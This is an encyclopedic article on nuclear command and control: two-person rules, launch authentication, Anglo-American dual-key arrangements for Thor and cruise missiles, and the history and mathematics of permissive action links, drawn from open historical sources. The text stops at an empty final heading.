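# Two-Person Rules, Authentication Codes and Dual-Key Procedures in Nuclear Forces

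## Always fire when ordered, never otherwise

States with nuclear weapons want them to work when the country's leader orders their use, even in the middle of an attack, and never to fire otherwise. To prevent unordered launches, armed forces put deliberate obstacles between an order and a launch. A two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present for a critical task, each able to spot a wrong act by the other. An authentication code lets whoever receives an order check that it comes from someone entitled to give it. A dual-key arrangement requires two officers, or two governments, to each act before a weapon can fire. These measures, along with coded locks on the weapons and votes between missile crews, are forms of designed friction, meaning steps that one person acting alone or in haste cannot complete.

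The United States has published far more about its procedures than any other nuclear power, so most of the vocabulary is American.

### The always/never dilemma

In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Peter Feaver (2017) treated what he calls the always/never dilemma as central to nuclear command and control. The "always" half comes from deterrence, because an adversary that believes a clever or massive first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. The "never" half comes from the risk that a single unauthorized or accidental detonation might start an escalation that nobody could stop.

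Measures that serve one of these goals tend to weaken the other. Feaver's example is pre-delegation, in which a president gives lower commanders advance authority to use the weapons. This makes it harder for an enemy to win by killing the president, but it also raises the chance that a confused or disobedient officer will fire. Strict central control has the opposite defect. A system that stops working when damaged will, in Feaver's phrase, "fail impotent", and he thinks this could invite the attack that deterrence exists to prevent.

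Feaver thinks each generation has to manage the dilemma, because the right balance shifts with technology and the threat. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has written on nuclear accidents, is more pessimistic. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that political authorities had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". The two differ more in tone than in practice, since Feaver also told the senators that there had been far too many close calls, though never a catastrophic accident. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019) wanted the current American modernization to put more weight on assuring control and on avoiding accidents and unwise use.

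### Positive and negative control

Specialists use the term "positive control" for the assurance that crews can use nuclear weapons when properly ordered, and "negative control" for the assurance that nobody can use them without a proper order.

The Air Force keeps the term "positive control" but usually replaces "negative control" with "nuclear surety". In *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the public affairs office of a Minuteman missile wing, Wiese reports an instructor's explanation of both terms. Positive control is the capability "to launch at the behest of the president", whatever stands in the way. Nuclear surety, according to the instructor, is the ability to prevent launches that the president has not ordered.

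Surety also has a broader official meaning. The Department of the Air Force instruction *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) repeats the Department of Defense's four standards for every nuclear weapon system. A weapon in an accident must not produce a nuclear yield, which the Department of Defense defines as anything above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon without orders from competent authority. There must be no inadvertent arming, launch or release. Weapons must also be physically secure.

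"Positive control" has had several meanings. In the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Operations* (2020), a doctrine manual that has since had a newer edition, the passage under that heading covers both responding to an order in time and checking that the order is genuine, so it includes both the "always" and "never" requirements. In its manual chapter *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), the Department of Defense applied the phrase to custody. American units that hold weapons for NATO allies keep them until a valid order authorizes release, in peace and war. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers during the Cold War, used the term for a procedure in which bombers that took off on warning flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to go on. This served the "always" requirement by getting the aircraft off the ground before an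 attack could destroy them, and it meant that they would return if they received no order or their radios failed.

### Two people, and who they have to be

The Air Force calls its two-person rule the two-person concept. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, describes how engineers built the rule into American missile silos by placing two keys so far apart that one person cannot turn both within the short time allowed. Most applications of the rule cover the routine work of mechanics, guards and couriers near weapons that no one is preparing to fire.

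Under the instruction, a team is at least two people authorized by a commander. Each must hold a reliability certification, have finished surety training, know the safety requirements of the task and have been designated to do it. Each must also be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure promptly. This last condition matters most, because a second person who cannot follow what the first is doing cannot check it. Two people with interim certification may not pair up, and a guard at the entrance may not count as the partner of someone inside.

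The rule applies in no-lone zones, areas around a weapon or critical component that nobody may occupy alone. Unqualified people may enter only for a specific task and when escorted by a two-person team. A violation occurs as soon as a lone individual has had the opportunity to tamper, even if no tampering takes place, and personnel who notice a violation must report it. Exceptions are chiefly for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the security of a weapon. The Air Force does not count war plan exercises as emergencies.

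The stated purpose of the Air Force's two-person rule has become more modest. In the 2013 version, as quoted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, the purpose was "to make sure" that a lone individual cannot perform an unauthorized act. Since 2020 it has been to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act, which more accurately describes what a partner can do. The Department of the Air Force forbids a pilot with only interim certification to fly a single-seat aircraft that carries nuclear weapons, which implies that the rule allows a fully certified pilot to do so alone.

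Certification comes from the Personnel Reliability Program (the Air Force instruction now says Personnel Reliability Assurance Program), which screens people with access to nuclear weapons and continues to monitor their mental, physical and personal fitness. Wiese describes the program as serving both halves of the dilemma by removing people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. Under the two-person rule, the second officer is there to judge whether the procedure is correct and the order authentic. The Air Force does not want that officer to judge whether the war is wise, and it selects people accordingly.

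### Where the rule came from

On October 15, 1958, Fred Iklé, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked largely for the Air Force, completed a memorandum on the risk of an accidental or unauthorized detonation. Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, calls it a key document in the history of nuclear safety. Iklé proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more of the environmental sensors that keep a warhead inert until it has gone through the physical conditions of a real delivery. He later recalled also recommending two people at critical controls, but Wellerstein's short summary does not mention this, so the evidence for it is Iklé's own memory.

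Sources disagree about when the two-person rule took effect. Reiter's encyclopedia entry, *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, dates it to the late 1950s, while other accounts give 1962. Reiter also dates the first coded locks to 1962, so some writers may have confused the two measures. They may also mean different rules. Reiter's requires two people to act simultaneously to fire a weapon, whereas the Air Force's concept covers anyone who touches one, and the services could easily have adopted these at different times. Wellerstein's primer on the rule, last updated in June 2018, still listed its history among the things to be added.

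### From the president to the crew

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, uses official documents and interviews to reconstruct the path of a launch order. If satellites or radars indicate an attack, officers bring advisers and then the president into an emergency conference. A military aide who stays near the president carries a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of preplanned strike options. The president chooses an option, or asks for a different one, and proves his identity with a code from a plastic card. The National Military Command Center at the Pentagon then turns the decision into an emergency action message, a coded order of reportedly about 150 characters. Crews receive it within seconds, compare its codes with sealed authenticators from a locked safe, and unlock the missiles with further codes from the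 message. Crews of land-based missiles then turn their keys together at the set time. Land-based missiles could leave about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall them after launch.

The two-person rule applies to the people who carry out an order to use nuclear weapons, but not to the president, who can give the order without anyone else's approval. The National Security Council wrote this sole authority into policy in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024.

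The checks at the top are human and informal. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an order out of the blue would ask for more information and bring in other officials. He also stressed the duty to refuse an illegal order. There would be time for such questions in that scenario, but under an apparent attack the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Senior officials have twice tried to add themselves as a second person. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers in 1974 to check with him or Henry Kissinger if Richard Nixon ordered a launch, and General Mark Milley asked in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term to be told of any such order. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates did not have to comply with either request.

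Missile crews cannot judge whether a launch order is lawful, because they sit underground with an authenticated message and almost no information about why it came. The officers who could decide are at the command center and at Strategic Command. Kehler found it implausible that they would execute an illegal order, though he conceded that it was possible. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, worried more about a president who is erratic during a war, when legal limits are looser and questions are harder to ask, than about one who goes mad in peacetime. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, discusses how concentrated launch authority should be in all nine nuclear-armed states.

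### What a friction step can do

A friction step can impose delay, add a second judgment, require something that only an outsider can supply, or verify who gave the order. Many steps serve more than one of these functions, and each function can fail in a different way.

Delay gives guards time to arrive and an angry person time to calm down. In 1996, the Department of Defense described "use control" as measures that prevent or delay unauthorized use while still allowing authorized use. One such measure is storing a critical component apart from its weapon until an emergency action message arrives. Delay does little harm when there is no crisis but a great deal when missiles are on the way.

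Requiring a second person's judgment catches slips and stops someone acting alone. It does not protect against two people who agree with each other or who have both been misled by the same faulty display, and the second person can check only what they can see.

Withholding protects better against a conspiring crew. If a missile will not accept a launch command until someone elsewhere has sent a code, the crew cannot launch it on their own, even if they all conspire. Coded locks on weapons work the same way, as long as the code is kept elsewhere. The serious drawback is that withholding also stops a loyal crew from carrying out a valid order if the person with the code is dead or the link is down. Most of the hard arguments over nuclear safeguards are about withholding.

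The president's card proves who is giving the order at the top of the chain of command, and the sealed authenticators do so at the bottom. These checks stop impostors, but they do not protect against a genuine president who has misread the situation.

Tighter controls can also backfire. Feaver described a "paradox of control" in which the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, even to the point of preventing them from doing their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to invent workarounds. Senior commanders may then know less about the real system than before. Feaver distinguishes hardware, such as locks, from software, the rules about who holds the codes, and "wetware", the people who apply the rules. Reviews of the American system, he told the senators, found problems in rules and people more often than in hardware. Engineers could still have removed people from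 the launch sequence decades ago, he noted, but every generation of strategic leaders has thought the idea foolhardy, since people can also catch errors.

### How commanders measure readiness

Strategic Command quantifies part of the "always" requirement. An instruction it issued in June 2020 defines the reliability of "command and control procedures" as the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and perform all the actions needed to commit a weapon when directed. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes the instruction, which the Nautilus Institute, a research group Hayes directs, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

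The crew must receive, decode, validate and authenticate the message, operate any coded lock and release the weapon within the time limit for its system, which starts when the message is transmitted. Each service chooses its own statistical method, subject to Strategic Command's approval, and reports results annually. The evidence comes from test flights that start, where feasible, with an exercise message, and from ground tests in which crews turn their keys and the sequence stops just short of launch. Strategic Command also grades the radio link between its airborne command post and the missile silos, rating 99 percent connectivity as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 percent as unacceptable.

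The result stays out of the main planning figures. Planners estimate the probability that a warhead arrives on target as

probability of arrival = prelaunch survival × weapon system reliability × probability of penetrating defenses × (1 − probability of clipping terrain)

and no term in that product stands for the crew or the message. The services report the crew figure to reveal deficiencies and trends. Hayes objects that this flatters the system. In his illustration, a missile with a reliability of 0.90 and a crew with a 0.85 chance of receiving and acting on a valid message give a combined 0.765. Both numbers are invented, since the government keeps the real values classified, but the arithmetic holds if the two probabilities are independent. He goes further and suggests that overstated reliability may make presidents readier to use the weapons. For that he offers no evidence that any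 president has relied on such a figure.

The definition also favors the "always" half of the dilemma. It credits a crew for acting on a valid message but not for correctly rejecting a false one, and it counts authentication only as a task to finish in time. For the "never" half, the Air Force has to rely on engineering analysis, because no test program can count unordered launches. It rates each hazard by its severity and by its probability over the life of the system, on a scale from one in ten down to one in a trillion.

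The "always" figure also might not hold in a war. Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who argued that connectivity under attack changes from minute to minute as aircraft move, batteries run down and ground stations disappear, so no single probability means much. Operators would improvise. Hayes argues that Strategic Command cannot rehearse this realistically in peacetime because doing so would undermine the authentication and control procedures that the system exists to enforce.

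## Dual-key missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey

When the United States placed missiles in allied countries in the late 1950s, it gave one of the two keys to an officer of the host country. That officer could refuse to turn it if his government did not want the missile fired, whereas both officers in an American missile crew take orders from the same president.

People use "dual key" for both two-officer and two-government control, but these protect against different dangers. A second officer in the same chain of command protects against a mistaken or rogue colleague, while a second government's key protects that government against its ally's decision. If only American officers had held the keys to the missiles in Britain, they would have launched on a valid order whatever London thought, however many of them had to agree.

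### The 1958 agreement

Thor was an American liquid-fueled missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. The Royal Air Force (RAF) operated sixty of them between 1958 and 1963, in groups of three, at airfields in eastern England. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and President Dwight Eisenhower had agreed on the deployment in principle in March 1957, and control of the missiles then took up much of the negotiation. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) recounts that the British government was under attack from the Labour opposition over American nuclear operations in Britain. It asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on American bases. A January 1958 draft contained the first two-key procedure.

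The two governments published their final terms in the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), signed on February 22. Britain would own the missiles, and British personnel would man them. The warheads would stay in "full United States ownership, custody and control". Launching the missiles would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments", made in the light of the circumstances and of their commitment to defend other NATO members. The text does not contain the word "key". The agreement would last at least five years, after which either side could end it on six months' notice.

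Two days later the defense minister, Duncan Sandys, presented the agreement to the House of Commons. According to Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament, he stressed that both governments, and not military commanders, would have to decide on a launch. Asked how, he said they would follow the same arrangements as under the Attlee-Truman agreement, a 1951 understanding about American bomber bases in Britain. Another member asked what those arrangements were, but Sandys did not describe them. George Brown, for Labour, objected that Britain would have much less control over Thor than over its own bombers because the warheads would be in American custody. Sandys replied that Britain had no plans to build a warhead for the missile.

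### Two keys and a fifteen-minute countdown

Launch orders reached each squadron by two routes. The American order went from Strategic Air Command through the headquarters of its 7th Air Division in Britain, and the British order went from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. At the site, starting the launch sequence required the RAF launch control officer's key, and arming the warhead required the American authentication officer's key. Without the American key, the missile could have flown but would not have produced a nuclear explosion.

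One former launch control officer described the countdown to Twigge and Scott as five phases lasting fifteen minutes in all:

1. The crew checked the equipment and targeting data and started the countdown.
2. They drew back the shelter, raised the missile and entered the targeting data.
3. They loaded the fuel and rechecked the target data and the valves.
4. They switched the missile to its own power and topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
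5. They received authenticated launch codes, turned the keys and started the engine.

A Thor crew could pause the countdown eight minutes before launch, with the missile upright but empty, or two minutes before launch, with it fueled. Commanders could therefore bring the force most of the way to firing before either government had committed itself. The Air Ministry wanted to hold the missiles at eight minutes whenever British bombers took off under positive control, which meant they would turn back unless ordered to continue. Since nobody could recall a missile, the decision to fire Thor would have to come at the same moment as the decision not to recall the bombers.

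### Why custody matters more than the key

The first plan was to store the warheads away from the Thor missiles. This would have given the American government a strong veto, because a British crew acting alone would have had no warheads to fit. Planners estimated that the missiles would take 57 hours to make ready if the warheads were at Lakenheath, an airfield in Suffolk, 24 hours if they were at the main Thor bases, and 15 minutes if they were already fitted. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the decision was made to fit the warheads, despite earlier Pentagon assurances to Congress that it would keep them apart from the missiles.

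American law required the United States to keep exclusive custody. An official warned Secretary of State Christian Herter that this had become hard to claim when "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". The official added that, by the same logic, an ally holding the other key could also claim exclusive custody.

A key gives a government a strong veto if that government also holds something the other side needs and cannot easily take. Britain had such a veto over Thor because its own airmen ran the sites and only one American took part in the launch procedure. Twigge and Scott think it "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal. The American veto was weaker once the warheads were on the missiles. The United States never fitted Thor with coded locks, known as permissive action links, and the two historians think it "perhaps not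 impossible" that a British crew could have armed a missile in a crisis. They found no sign that any crew considered it.

The American key was also bypassed by accident in 1960, when an RAF officer armed a Thor by leaning on the key position. Sandys had told Parliament that the warheads would remain unarmed and that an accidental launch was impossible. The manufacturer and the US Air Force corrected the fault on all the missiles. Another launch control officer recalled that working out ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses. Much of this evidence comes from officers' memories decades later, though the historians checked it against archives where they could.

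The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 strained the dual-key arrangement at the command level. Strategic Air Command went to its second-highest alert on October 24, while Bomber Command reached the equivalent of the third-highest only on October 27, so the two officers at each site belonged to forces at different states of readiness. Fifty-nine of the sixty Thors were ready to fire within fifteen minutes. Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, who led Bomber Command, later said that he had repeatedly tried to telephone the Air Ministry and Strategic Air Command and that nobody answered until the crisis was over. His senior staff officer, Stewart Menaul, wrote that Cross had been in continuous contact with both. If Cross was right, a launch still required both governments to agree, but the British commander had no working contact with either side's higher command.

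### The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

The United States also deployed thirty Jupiter missiles, similar in range to Thor, in Italy and fifteen in Turkey. The Thor agreement served as a precedent, but the Jupiters came under NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who is always an American officer. British negotiators had kept Thor out of his control and tied it to Bomber Command and Strategic Air Command. Thor was also publicly debated in Britain in a way the Jupiters were not in Italy and Turkey.

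The main American worry about the Jupiters was that somebody would fire one without permission. At the height of the Cuban crisis, this fear about the missiles in Turkey preoccupied President John F. Kennedy and other senior officials. They were concerned that the host's forces might use an American warhead on their own, even though an American was supposed to hold one of the keys.

Britain and the United States withdrew Thor by August 1963. British ministers considered it expensive, and too slow and exposed to survive a first strike and retaliate. The Jupiters left Italy and Turkey the same year.

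### Britain's argument over cruise missiles in 1983

In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 new American missiles in Europe unless arms talks with the Soviet Union made this unnecessary. According to a UK Government leaflet (1983), 160 of them, all ground-launched cruise missiles, would go to two British bases, Greenham Common and Molesworth. The Americans would own and operate these missiles as well as the warheads, whereas Britain's veto over Thor had come from owning and operating the missiles itself.

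The government relied on the Attlee-Truman understanding, restated in a 1952 communiqué, that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency "would be a matter for joint decision". Thatcher (1982) wrote to David Owen, a former foreign secretary, that this understanding fully protected British interests and had covered every American system in Britain except Thor under successive governments, including the one in which he had served.

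William Rodgers, a former Labour defense minister who had left the party, opened a late-night debate in February 1983 (Hansard 1983). He defined a dual key as meaning that no missile could fly, and no warhead could be armed, without explicit decisions by both the president and the prime minister, sent separately and carried out in the firing system by personnel of both countries. He noted that the 1952 communiqué covered the "use of bases", while the Thor agreement had covered the "launch" of missiles. The difference mattered because crews would drive the cruise missiles away from their bases before firing. David Penhaligon, a Liberal, feared a "maverick President" and wanted the prime minister to have a physical way of saying no.

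Peter Blaker, the armed forces minister, answered that joint decision meant more than consultation and covered the cruise missiles. He refused to explain the procedure, as had every government since 1952. He said a dual key had only ever existed where the host country owned the missile, aircraft or gun, and that it did not necessarily involve a physical lock. The Americans had offered the missiles on dual-key terms, but accepting would have meant buying them and providing well over 1,000 more British servicemen.

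Defense Secretary Michael Heseltine put the cost at about £1 billion over ten years (Hansard, *Cruise Missiles*). According to a written answer in Hansard (1983), this was a broad ministry estimate from 1979, updated to current prices, for buying 160 missiles with their launchers, support equipment and spares. It excluded servicemen's pay. The £1 billion was therefore the price of a British-owned cruise missile force, not of a second key on an American one. Rodgers believed that Washington would agree to the cheaper option, with joint crews and a British communications channel. Blaker conceded that the government had not asked, because it was satisfied with the existing arrangements.

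Ministers had other reasons in private. The minutes of a meeting Thatcher chaired on March 8, published as the UK Cabinet's *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983), do not mention the £1 billion. NATO wanted the missiles partly to convince Soviet leaders that an attack on Europe would bring in American nuclear forces, and ministers thought a dual-key system would deter less well than a single key. Asking for a dual key would suggest that Britain now wanted to restrain the United States, and might damage cooperation over Trident, the American submarine missile Britain was buying. Italy would then ask for the same. West Germany could not accept a share of control over weapons able to reach Soviet territory, and had agreed to take missiles only if another European country took them on similar conditions. Ministers feared that the whole 1979 decision could collapse.

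Denzil Davies, a Labour member, had raised a related point in the Commons, asking what reason remained for having American missiles under American responsibility if Britain really could stop a launch. Ministers were telling British voters that the prime minister's agreement to a launch was essential, but they needed Soviet leaders to believe that this requirement would not obstruct one. Keeping the procedure secret made it easier to maintain both positions, which may help explain why the government resisted publishing it. The critics had the stronger argument about cost, but the government had a serious case about the alliance that it could not easily make in public.

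Ministers also considered a middle course, in which the prime minister's assent would travel separately to the base through British channels and an order to fire would be valid only once that assent arrived. They agreed to seek a larger British share of the force guarding the missiles, up to two-thirds. They reasoned that the missiles could not in practice leave their bases without RAF help, and that a president who expected Britain to refuse had many other weapons under sole American control.

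The British and American governments rewrote the Murphy-Dean agreement, a secret 1958 agreement on procedure. *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles* (Burr, 2021) shows from declassified papers that the new version extended joint decision to the launch of cruise missiles but let NATO's commander move them off their bases in an emergency. In May 1983 President Ronald Reagan said that neither country would act independently of the other, and that this "constitutes a sort of veto power". Britain had a documented promise from the American government, but no device to stop a launch if a president broke it.

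The polls do not settle whether a dual key would have won public support for the missiles. Frank Allaun, a Labour opponent of the missiles, cited 54 percent against them and 32 percent in favor. Owen told Heseltine that polls showed a majority would accept them with a dual key, but gave no figures. Question wording also varied, and one question recorded in Ipsos' *Cruise missiles* described the weapons as "American-controlled". By October 1985, with missiles already in Britain, a Gallup poll found a majority for keeping them without a dual key, according to Cowton's *Cruise Finds Favour with 52%* (1985).

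### Shared control today

The American cruise missiles left Britain after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, but the division of labor used for Thor continues in NATO's arrangements for aircraft. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe, under American custody, for allied pilots to drop from their own countries' aircraft in a war. Early on, American visitors found such weapons under weak guard on allied aircraft, and custody is now much stricter.

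NATO says publicly that a nuclear mission would need approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, where member governments consult on nuclear policy, and authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. The host country's firmest veto is to refuse to send its aircraft, but that would not stop the United States from using other weapons.

In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission. Britain would own the aircraft, as it owned the Thor missiles. If the United States keeps custody of the bombs, as it does elsewhere in NATO, either government could block their use from British aircraft, so Britain could not use them independently.

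Belarus is a harder case because most of the public evidence is statements by two presidents. In March 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station shorter-range nuclear weapons there. He said Russia would keep control of them, and compared the plan with American practice in Europe. He also said that Russia had supplied Belarus with an Iskander missile system and helped adapt ten Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, has repeatedly claimed a say in the weapons' use. If Belarusian crews operate the launchers and aircraft, he could plausibly refuse to let them fire. This veto would not let him order a nuclear strike without Russian consent, or prevent Russia from firing with its own crews.

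## Coded locks on weapons

An ally with an American bomb loaded on its aircraft could in practice take off and use it, whatever the custody agreement required. The United States addressed this problem with the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The lock allows one person to hold the weapon while another controls the code.

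### The sentry on the airfield

Late in 1960, members of the congressional committee that oversaw the nuclear program toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Allied squadrons kept a few aircraft on quick reaction alert, with American bombs attached and pilots ready to leave within minutes. In a 2005 interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew recalled that the only American at one base was a soldier with a rifle, eighteen or nineteen years old. When the soldier said he was guarding the weapon, Agnew asked what he would do if the four pilots came out and got into their aircraft, and whether he would shoot something. Agnew came away thinking the arrangement was ridiculous.

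Other versions of the story end differently. In the National Security Archive's version, which Gizmodo quotes, the aircraft were German and Agnew advised the guard to fire at the bombs, saying "shoot at those things and don't worry about it." A textbook chapter, *Nuclear Command and Control*, opens with a version in which the sentry, at a German airfield, says he would shoot the pilot and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb. Agnew's 2005 account contains neither instruction. In all three accounts, the only American control at the aircraft was one young man with a rifle.

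The legislators were also alarmed because the law required exclusive American custody. In a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said the inspectors had found "just a token custody" on the American side. He worried about espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers seized the weapons. He also thought most members of Congress wrongly believed the military was following the law as written, when it had in effect given up possession of the weapons on alert aircraft.

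Who first thought of a lock is less clear. Agnew claimed the idea and resented seeing others credited with it. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* reports that the Joint Committee also claimed it, but that the earliest evidence points to Fred Iklé's work at RAND, which preceded the European tour. Agnew and the committee, rather than Iklé, pushed the idea through the government.

### A demonstration that went wrong

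Agnew wrote a report proposing an electronic lock inside the weapon, and the director of Los Alamos sent it to Washington in January 1961. Agnew sought engineering help from Donald Cotter at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. They built a rough working model and took it to the committee. Agnew had rehearsed a script in which he announced that a red light would come on, but the green one came on instead. He switched to letting Cotter act first and then described whichever light came on as the correct result. "Didn't work but we didn't tell them," he said in 2005. Holifield later recalled the laboratories assuring the committee that a device could be ready quite quickly.

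Sandia's safety engineers had reached a similar conclusion by another route. According to the National Security Archive (2022), their October 1961 report recommended a two-man rule together with coded controls against unauthorized use. The two measures cover different cases, since a second guard can stop a lone intruder but do little against a squadron acting on its own government's orders.

The armed services disliked the idea. Agnew remembered them objecting that locks implied distrust and that a crew might never receive the code. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. Sandia sometimes hurt its own case. When its managers called a different safety device, a sensor that guarded against handling mistakes, a "goofproofer", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off"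 personnel. The engineers renamed the locks from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links, which sounded less restrictive.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*. It committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons already with NATO commands or due to go there, whether in American or allied hands. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, though some later accounts, including the textbook chapter, describe it as a response to that crisis.

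Kennedy attached a memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of technical difficulty:

1. Stop an individual psychotic.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Stop American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

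Wiesner thought existing safeguards had partly met the first aim. He expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against disturbed individuals and to deter unauthorized use by troops. The locks could not fully achieve the fourth aim without a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if someone tampered with it. His review did not cover the second aim, which troubled Congress most.

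He then priced five programs. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would cost about $3 million and be finished in June 1963. The widest added all American weapons committed to NATO, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, and would take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the widest, at about $23 million.

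The order still left out many weapons. Wiesner's program had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon for front-line infantry, because of its size and because troops might deploy it so far forward. The order also did not cover weapons outside NATO commands, such as the bombers and long-range missiles based in the United States. In an August 1963 memorandum, *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the U.S. Department of Defense put off a decision on that missile until a feasibility report arrived. Submarine missiles went without coded locks for decades.

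Congress had started the campaign for locks, but its members thought Kennedy had gone too far. Holifield wanted locks where allies had access to the weapons, but said that on American ships they might cause delay for no benefit. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sided with him. Administration officials favored treating every NATO member alike, and locking only the allies' weapons would have openly signaled distrust. The narrower program would have been enough to protect against allies, but unlike Kennedy's choice, it would not have addressed Wiesner's first and third dangers in American units.

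### How the locks work

A coded switch inside the weapon prevents arming until it receives the right number. To unlock the early version, two custodians connected a portable decoder to the weapon by cable and turned knobs to enter a four-digit code. Each knew only two of the digits, an arrangement called split knowledge. The switch's small gears and cams then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock it.

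As an interim measure for weapons that could not easily take this device, Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock. It would cover the socket for a plug that the weapon needed before it could arm.

The U.S. Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) called the coded switches "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" over nuclear weapons. By then the laboratories had produced several generations of these switches. Open sources describe the main ones as follows, though they disagree on some code lengths.

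| Lock | Code | Typical weapons | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three to five digits | Artillery shells, demolition charges, short-range rockets | Blocks access to a necessary part or circuit |
| Category A | One code of four digits | Pershing missile | Electromechanical switch and portable decoder |
| Category B | One code of four digits | Aircraft bombs | Pilot can enter the code from the cockpit; crews can check, relock and change it |
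| Category D | Several codes of six digits | Lance missile, later bombs and shells | Selective unlocking, training codes, limited tries and disabling |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Newer weapons | Longer code and more electronics |

There was also a Category C, which had a six-digit code and allowed a limited number of tries, but many references omit it and it may have been a late model of Category B. Twelve digits is probably close to the practical limit, since, according to the textbook chapter, American laboratories found that people could not use longer codes under battlefield conditions.

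The disabling features address the problem that Wiesner could not solve in 1962. In the later designs, entering too many wrong codes or trying to get around the lock makes the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilds it. The custodians can also disable it if they are about to lose it.

According to the textbook chapter, a warhead needs three things before it will detonate: authorization, which national leaders give through the code; the right environment, such as the acceleration of a missile flight; and a clear signal of intent from the officer in charge. The lock controls only authorization, and it does not prevent a missile from being launched. In the 1980s William Stevens, a safety engineer at Sandia, objected to the Army's plans for the Pershing II because he feared a deliberate, unauthorized launch. According to the National Security Archive, an Army captain solved the problem with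 a second coded device on the missile's first stage.

### What a split code is worth

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. A custodian who knows two of the digits has only 100 left to try. If each wrong attempt occupies the switch for as long as a right one, working through all of them takes

100 × 0.5 minutes = 50 minutes at best, and 100 × 2.5 minutes = 250 minutes at worst.

On average the custodian would succeed in about half that time. An outsider who knew none of the digits would need between three and a half and seventeen days to try every value. The split therefore protects well against an outsider but much less well against the custodian, whom it was meant to restrain. It delays the custodian by an hour or a few hours, which helps only if somebody notices and responds.

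With a six-digit code and an illustrative limit of ten tries, the outsider has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the code, however long he holds the weapon. A custodian who knows three of the digits has a one in 100 chance. Without the limit, that custodian would find the code within 8 to 42 hours, so the limit matters more than the extra digits. Its drawback is that a frightened but loyal crew that keeps mistyping a valid code could lose the use of its weapon when a real order comes.

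A better way to split a code is to give each custodian a full four-digit number and make the real code the sum of the two, dropping the leading 1 if the sum has five digits. If one holds 7310 and the other 7519, the sum is 14829 and the code is 4829. A lone custodian then faces all 10,000 possibilities, instead of the 100 that remain when each holds two digits of the code. The textbook chapter describes this method and notes that banks use it for the keys of cash machines. Its drawback is that two people have to add correctly under stress.

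In 1979 two cryptographers, George Blakley and Adi Shamir, separately worked out how to share a secret among larger groups. Suppose the unlock code is the point where a line crosses an axis, and each minister receives one random point on that line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, but any two ministers can combine their points to draw the right line and read off the code. By placing the line inside a plane and giving generals points on the plane, a government could require two ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals. The chapter links this mathematics to American fears in the late 1970s that a Soviet strike on Washington would leave the arsenal intact but useless. It cites no declassified document showing the scheme in use.

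### Who holds the numbers

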